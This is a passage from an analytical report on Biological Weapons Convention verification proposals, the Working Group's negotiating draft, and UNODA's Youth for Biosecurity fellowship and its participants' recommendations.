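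Malygina's regime would be the hardest to negotiate. She suggested that states submit declarations within a year after a binding instrument took effect, then accept inspections of certain types of facility, and after five years provide more information and accept more intensive inspections. This would require agreed definitions, lists and inspection methods, and an organisation to apply them. The regime is close to the protocol that states failed to agree on in 2001. Phasing it in would spread the burden over time, but a state would have to commit to the later stages before seeing whether the earlier ones worked.

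Lele also wanted one process for everyone, but his would extend further, to private laboratories and supply chains. Verifiers would need wide access to companies while protecting their commercial secrets. He added that verifiers should consider intent as well as capability, but he did not specify in his answer who would judge a government's intentions.

Littlewood saw little sense in putting every country through the same intrusive procedures when allegations have concerned fewer than a tenth of states parties. He preferred light checks in most cases and very intrusive ones when warranted. A government or group of allies can start such assessments without a new treaty, but other states have little reason to accept the results. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries and their European partners firmly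 denied. Another purely national finding would not have resolved the dispute. Littlewood's model also needs a rule for when a state moves from light to intrusive checks, and the accused state would contest that decision before anything else.

His first priority, which the primer had left out, was to confirm whether anyone had used biological weapons. The UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism for investigating alleged use. It is separate from the Convention, and by 2019 it had never handled a biological case, according to UNIDIR.

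Shearer considered it impossible to assess all the biology going on in the world. He would use "compliance assessment" only for judging whether particular activities are legal, and "verification" for checking whether states carry out specific tasks, such as passing laws, submitting declarations, cooperating under Article X and paying their contributions. A new protocol would have to define the tasks. His proposal is probably the most practical of the four, but a government could carry out every task and still run a secret weapons programme. Shearer conceded that states might never be confident enough in each other's compliance.

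UNIDIR presented the paper at a lunchtime event on 6 December 2024, during the Working Group's fifth session. UNIDIR's *Options for BWC verification* (2024) lists Revill and Shearer as speakers with Alonso Martínez Ruiz, a Mexican diplomat and one of the two Friends of the Chair on compliance and verification. The programme also covered possible models and the role of science. The event is the most direct link between UNIDIR's research and the people preparing the text, but it does not show that Martínez adopted anything from the paper.

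### National laws and practical tools

Littlewood and Shearer both treated national laws as evidence that a state takes the Convention seriously. UNODA (2023) published a *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* for the officials who write and apply these laws. A consultant prepared the guide under the direction of the Implementation Support Unit. The European Union funded this work, and Norway paid for translation into all six UN languages.

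The guide has seven modules. The first two explain how to choose a national contact point, find gaps in existing law and start drafting. The other five cover criminal penalties, controls on transfers, biosafety and biosecurity, emergency preparedness, and cooperation under Article X. Examples from countries as different as Kenya, Cuba, Denmark and Niue show that a small state does not have to copy the laws of a large one. The guide has no formal status and creates no new obligations, which probably made it easier for experts from many governments to contribute. Martínez and Revill were among the experts who contributed.

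UNIDIR also maintains a database of national measures under the Convention. Such a database makes it much easier than it was in 1993 to monitor legislation, one of the original VEREX measures. It can show that a law exists, but not whether anyone enforces it.

The Technical Briefs session of 21 August 2026, where RAND presented its risk scale, also covered other practical tools. Lopez Conte reports that the World Health Organization showed a questionnaire that helps governments and institutions find gaps in how they manage biological risks. IBBIS, which works on biosecurity in science, presented an open-source system that helps companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Both tools are mainly useful for prevention and national implementation.

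Two other projects deal more directly with verification. VERTIC, an organisation that specialises in treaty monitoring, and King's College London adapted a method from nuclear safeguards. They worked through hypothetical weapons programmes, noted what outsiders might observe, and checked which monitoring measures would detect it. When they applied the method to the existing confidence-building measures, they found important gaps. Negotiators can use the method to compare combinations of measures by confidence, intrusiveness and cost, which VEREX's general conclusion did not allow.

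The VERIBIO project, run by two universities in Hamburg, is studying how to monitor industrial processes without exposing a company's confidential information. It uses an AI model to look for deviations from what inspectors would expect. The research is at an early stage, but it addresses one of the objections that contributed to the protocol's failure.

### What the negotiating text proposes

The Working Group has not designed a verification system. In 2023, Revill called a complete blueprint for one highly unlikely and hoped for a road map instead. The draft that the Working Group received in October 2025 recommends creating another group, open to all states parties, to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones.

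The new group would consider seven subjects:

- on-site and off-site approaches;
- mandatory declarations;
- relevant science and technology;
- combinations of measures;
- institutional arrangements, including a possible new organisation;
- investigations of alleged violations;
- expertise in all regions.

The draft also encourages states to test measures together with industry. Trials are useful for finding practical problems, but according to UNIDIR, the many practice visits governments held in the 1990s did not persuade the states that opposed visits.

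Some of the draft's wording resembles the primer's, including the statements that measures should relate to specific obligations and that combinations of measures could produce more credible evidence. The second point dates back to VEREX, so it is poor evidence of UNIDIR's influence. In December 2023, Martínez and his fellow Friend of the Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that any arrangement must be politically palatable, technologically feasible and financially viable. The primer had discussed the same constraints a few months earlier, but experienced diplomats could easily have arrived at them without it.

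In August 2025, the Implementation Support Unit told delegates that twenty days of meetings a year would cost about $600,000, or roughly 30 per cent of the Convention's annual budget. This estimate, reported in CBW Events' *Compliance and verification* (2025), excludes any additional staff time. The Unit did not estimate the cost of verification itself, since nobody yet knows what it would involve.

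By February 2026 there was clear consensus that the group should exist, but delegations disagreed about its mandate, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted to limit verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require the destruction of stocks. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, while others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as Article III's ban on helping others acquire these weapons. Shearer's broad definition would suit the delegations that wanted to include Article X, while the primer's narrower focus is closer to the American position.

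States also disagreed over whether every verification measure must be legally binding. Some insisted on this, while others could accept a binding core with additional voluntary measures. In August 2026 the United States again questioned the words "legally-binding", and India asked that any arrangement apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner", much as Lele and Malygina had recommended. Iran and Russia had both objected to the wider draft. In 2025 Iran had argued that all parts of the Working Group's mandate deserved equal treatment, while others wanted to give the new group priority.

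On the last day of the August session, the Dutch facilitator presented a compromise on what the group would discuss, using language from the prohibitions in Article I. CBW Events reported that almost all of the sub-paragraphs on those topics were then marked green. Under the October 2025 draft, the new group would adopt its own report by consensus and submit it to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032. States parties could act on it sooner only by calling a special conference.

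## The Youth for Biosecurity Initiative

UNODA's Youth for Biosecurity Initiative trains young scientists from developing countries. Some of them could later take part in work like that of the proposed group on verification, since most of today's delegates will have moved to other posts by the time that group issues its report. The initiative began in 2019 as a Biosecurity Diplomacy Workshop and has been a yearly fellowship since 2023. In her *Remarks to Open the Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship 2026*, the head of UNODA, Izumi Nakamitsu (2026), said it had more than 140 alumni from 56 countries.

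### From a workshop to a fellowship

The 2021 workshop had 29 participants. The next was held online in February and March 2022, with 30 participants from 15 countries. UNODA described four aims for its youth work at the time: to strengthen developing countries' defences against the misuse of biology, to give young people more chances to contribute to the Convention's meetings, to widen access to education and contacts, and to encourage governments to involve young people at home. Only the second aim concerns the negotiations directly. In 2023 UNODA added a research project and a week in Geneva.

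UNODA's Geneva branch runs the programme with the Implementation Support Unit, and the European Union is the main funder. According to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), part of the money comes from a 2024 decision that committed more than 2.7 million euros to support the Convention as a whole. EEAS did not say how much goes to the fellowship. The United Kingdom and the Global Health Security Fund, a Geneva non-profit, also helped pay for the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Switzerland contributed in kind.

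In its call for applicants, *Apply for the 2025 Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship*, UNODA said it chose developing countries because more than 90 per cent of the world's young people live there. Nakamitsu gave the more specific reason that young people from these countries rarely get to take part in discussions under the Convention. The training is also a small example of the cooperation promised in Article X.

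### One cohort, step by step

Applicants for the 2025 fellowship had until 7 April to apply. They had to be under 35, have an advanced degree in the life sciences or a related field, speak and write good English, and be citizens of a state party eligible for development aid. This is a broad category, and the 2025 fellows came from China, Mexico and Kazakhstan as well as Benin and Nepal. The previous year's call, UNODA's *Apply to the Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship 2024*, asked for a short CV and a letter of recommendation.

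A jury of eight helped to choose the fellows. UNODA listed four of the previous year's fellows on the jury, along with staff of the Global Health Security Fund and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that also works on biological threats. The 20 fellows came from 20 countries, and some were well into their careers. Zia Ashraf of Pakistan, for example, had more than nine years' experience in biosecurity and had mentored over 1,000 professionals, according to UNODA's (2025) profiles.

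The fellows then attended five online seminars between 16 June and 23 July. UNODA's *Youth for Biosecurity Fellows explore topics related to the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) lists the subjects as the Convention, national implementation, science diplomacy, protecting biotechnology from misuse, and compliance and verification. UNIDIR's research was part of the teaching at least once, in 2023, when UNODA's reading list on compliance included the 2022 paper by Revill, Borrie and Lennane on the failed protocol.

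For their research project, the fellows prepared scientific posters with proposals for strengthening biosecurity. They presented the posters at a side event on 11 August, the first day of the Working Group's sixth session. During the week, an expert panel judged the posters and the public voted on them. The fellows also watched the formal meeting, heard briefings from UNIDIR and the World Health Organization, visited a Swiss laboratory that specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and discussed careers with two former fellows.

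They had so much else to do that they could only have seen part of the negotiation. They also left after the first week of the two-week session, before delegates received the proposal to model the science mechanism on the chemical weapons board.

### Four editions and a programme for women

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 2,500 | Over 2,400 | Over 900 |
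| Applicants' countries | 84 | Not given | 115 | 92 |
| Fellows | 20, from 17 countries | 20 | 20, from 20 countries | 21 |
| Share accepted | About 2.5% | About 0.8% | About 0.8% | About 2.3% |
| Working Group session | Second | Fourth | Sixth | Ninth |

UNODA reported receiving over 600 per cent more applications in 2023 than in previous years, and took this as a sign of unprecedented enthusiasm. But 2023 was also the first year the programme included a trip to Geneva.

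The fall in 2026 probably had practical causes too. *United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship 2026* (Ogar, 2026), a post on a website for job and grant seekers, reproduces the call, which required a certificate of English proficiency. The year before, applicants had needed only a strong command of the language. Language tests cost money, which matters in a programme for people from poorer countries. The deadline was also a month earlier than the year before.

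The format has changed little since 2023, although the fellows' contact with diplomats has varied. In 2023 they met more than ten diplomats, including the Working Group's Chair, and a jury of diplomats chose the best posters. The 2024 fellows played a biosecurity diplomacy game designed for them, according to UNODA's *2024 Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship Programme* (2024). In 2026 the Chair spoke at the poster exhibition, which covered national implementation, emerging technologies, international cooperation and the links between human, animal and environmental health.

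In late 2025 UNODA ran a separate, EU-funded Young Women for Biosecurity Fellowship to mark the 50th anniversary of the Convention's entry into force. Ten women scientists from developing countries attended four online seminars in November on the Convention, gender, science diplomacy and leadership. They then spent 8 to 12 December in Geneva, during the Working Group's seventh session. According to UNODA's *Young Women Active in Biosecurity Participate in Fellowship Programme* (2025), they worked with ten members of NTI's Next Generation for Biosecurity Delegation on a joint report.

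### What the participants proposed

The joint report followed several earlier documents. Participants in the 2021 workshop drafted a Youth Declaration for Biosecurity under UNODA's guidance and launched it alongside that year's Meeting of States Parties. They asked for quotas for young people in national delegations, more training scholarships for poorer countries, and university teaching on biological risks, according to the *5th Quarterly Newsletter* (2025) of the International Biological Security Education Network (IBSEN), based at London Metropolitan University.

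Alumni and other young people took recommendations to the Ninth Review Conference in 2022. Delegates from iGEM, a foundation that runs a student competition in synthetic biology, helped draft them. Fellows and other youth groups prepared more recommendations in 2024. The drafters emphasised the risks of new technologies, wanted states to treat compliance and verification as separate concepts, and favoured a phased approach to verification, beginning with transparency. They also wanted a permanent decision-making body in which governments would share power with other groups.

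In the joint report, Sasi Kumar, Chinchilla-Adell, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections and a Call for Action*, reviewed progress and made new proposals:

| Subject | Main proposals | What they said states had done |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Cover agents that damage materials or infrastructure; check biosecurity at every stage of research; limit advanced AI design tools to qualified, identifiable users | Named AI and synthetic biology as key challenges; suggested a science review mechanism |
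| Compliance | Reward states that host visits or join peer reviews; create a confidential crisis channel | Moved towards separating compliance from verification; increasingly supported a new working group |
| National implementation | Bring agencies, universities and companies together in a national body; report every two years; build regional networks | Added a post to the Implementation Support Unit; reached no consensus on the Article X database |
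| Youth participation | Reserve places in delegations and scientific bodies; create a youth rapporteur to address plenaries; set targets or quotas | Advanced biosecurity education; made no explicit commitment to youth representation |

UNODA staff helped run the drafting, but the views are the participants' own, so the report could include proposals that the secretariat could not make.

The compliance proposals were the easiest for delegates to use because the participants wrote them as amendments to numbered paragraphs of the December 2025 draft. Under one amendment, the Implementation Support Unit would provide a secure channel for states to raise concerns and share evidence until the new working group had developed something better. Either a state or the Unit could start an exchange, and only the states involved and the Unit could see it. States might settle some concerns this way before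 they became public accusations. But if the Unit started an exchange, it would have to judge that the concern about a state warranted a response, which would be hard to reconcile with its neutrality.

The science proposals were less closely tied to the negotiation. The participants asked for places for young people and women on scientific bodies, but did not comment on the review mechanism's size, reporting or use of consensus, which delegates were trying to settle. Their wider definition of biological weapons may be unnecessary, because the test in Article I is an agent's purpose, whatever its target. They suggested using research identifiers such as ORCID to identify the users of AI tools, but these would be a weak safeguard on their own because people register for them without proving who they are.

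### Whether the proposals reached the text

Fellows observe the Working Group's plenary sessions but present their own work outside them. In August 2024, their posters stood in the corridor outside the meeting room, and NTI and UNODA held a lunchtime event on young people's ideas. According to UNODA, the 2026 exhibition opened outside the Assembly Hall during the lunch break. Delegates can stop and talk to the fellows, but governments are not required to respond to the posters.

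Sasi Kumar and colleagues described several developments as having "echoed" or "mirrored" earlier youth recommendations, but they named no state that had cited those recommendations, and most of the similarities have simpler explanations. Governments were proposing science reviews decades before the youth programme existed. The Ninth Review Conference approved the Unit's extra post in 2022, so that decision cannot have been a response to the 2024 recommendations. In *Future leaders of synthetic biology bring their unique voices*, Boldrini reported that Ying-Chiang Lee, an iGEM delegate who helped draft the 2022 recommendations, was encouraged that some states "were already doing what we were proposing". Lee's comment suggests that the proposals were realistic, but also that those states had not needed them.

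The closest match in the negotiating text is a proposed international network for biosecurity education. Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, the network would develop free teaching materials, support exchanges of students and teachers, and offer a fellowship programme on relevant science. The passage does not mention youth representation. The idea more likely came from IBSEN than from the fellows, because IBSEN had promoted such a network since the 2022 conference and reported that the Chair's earlier papers had mentioned IBSEN by name.

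Other proposals are far from agreement. The participants wanted states to make ethical guidelines mandatory, including the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary model for scientists' codes of conduct. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentions the Tianjin guidelines, and Iran wanted only to "take note" of them, according to CBW Events. Quotas for women would be at least as difficult to agree on, because the United States objected to mentioning gender in the criteria for choosing scientific experts. CBW Events' daily reports on the August session mention no debate about the crisis channel or a youth rapporteur.

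### What the alumni have done

Training may still matter if former fellows later advise governments or join delegations. Peter Babigumira Ahabwe, a former fellow, works at Uganda's public health emergency centre, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Peter Ahabwe Babigumira*. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations' *Peter Babigumira Ahabwe* (2025) describes him as a Friend of the Chair of the Working Group. He was listed as a speaker at three side events at the August 2026 session, including a UNIDIR event on the biotechnology industry and a United States event on Article VII.

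His career is only weak evidence of the programme's effect, because he had won an NTI biosecurity competition in 2018, as the Infectious Diseases Institute in Uganda reported. The fellowship may have given him contacts in Geneva, but he was working in the field before UNODA held its first workshop. Alex Kyabarongo, another Ugandan, helped write the 2022 recommendations and has interned at the Implementation Support Unit, according to NTI's *Alex Kyabarongo*. He attended the Review Conference as an iGEM delegate, so little of his career can be credited to UNODA's programme either.

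Other alumni have worked mainly in their own countries. Nigerians from three cohorts wrote a student handbook on biosafety and biosecurity, and two Kenyan alumnae spoke at an online event for 150 young people in 2022. This work fits the programme's aim of strengthening national capacity, and it can be useful whether or not the Working Group reaches agreement. In its accounts of the four editions, UNODA does not name any fellow who later joined a national delegation. UNODA selects fellows as individuals, so their governments have no obligation to use them afterwards.

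UNIDIR has tried a more direct approach with an advanced course on the Convention, which ran from October 2024 to February 2025 with British funding. Its 25 participants came mainly from developing countries and included government officials, scientists and people from civil society. They studied the Working Group's main topics, then spent a week in Geneva doing exercises, including a simulation of the science mechanism. The Chair and several Friends of the Chair supported the teaching. Officials who already work on the Convention can use such training at the next session, while a young scientist may wait years for a chance to use it. In July 2025 the organisers were still looking for money to repeat the course.

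IBSEN called the fellowship's impact "difficult to quantify" and pointed to the 2021 declaration as proof that participants had become engaged. The declaration shows they were active soon after their training, but not whether they stayed in the field. UNODA mostly publishes numbers of applicants, speakers and alumni, and these are not always consistent. One UNODA page lists over 120 participants from 99 countries, while IBSEN counted 49 countries for the same number of people.

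A better test would compare the later careers of fellows with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. UNODA received more than 2,400 applications for 20 places in 2025, so it must have turned down many equally qualified people.
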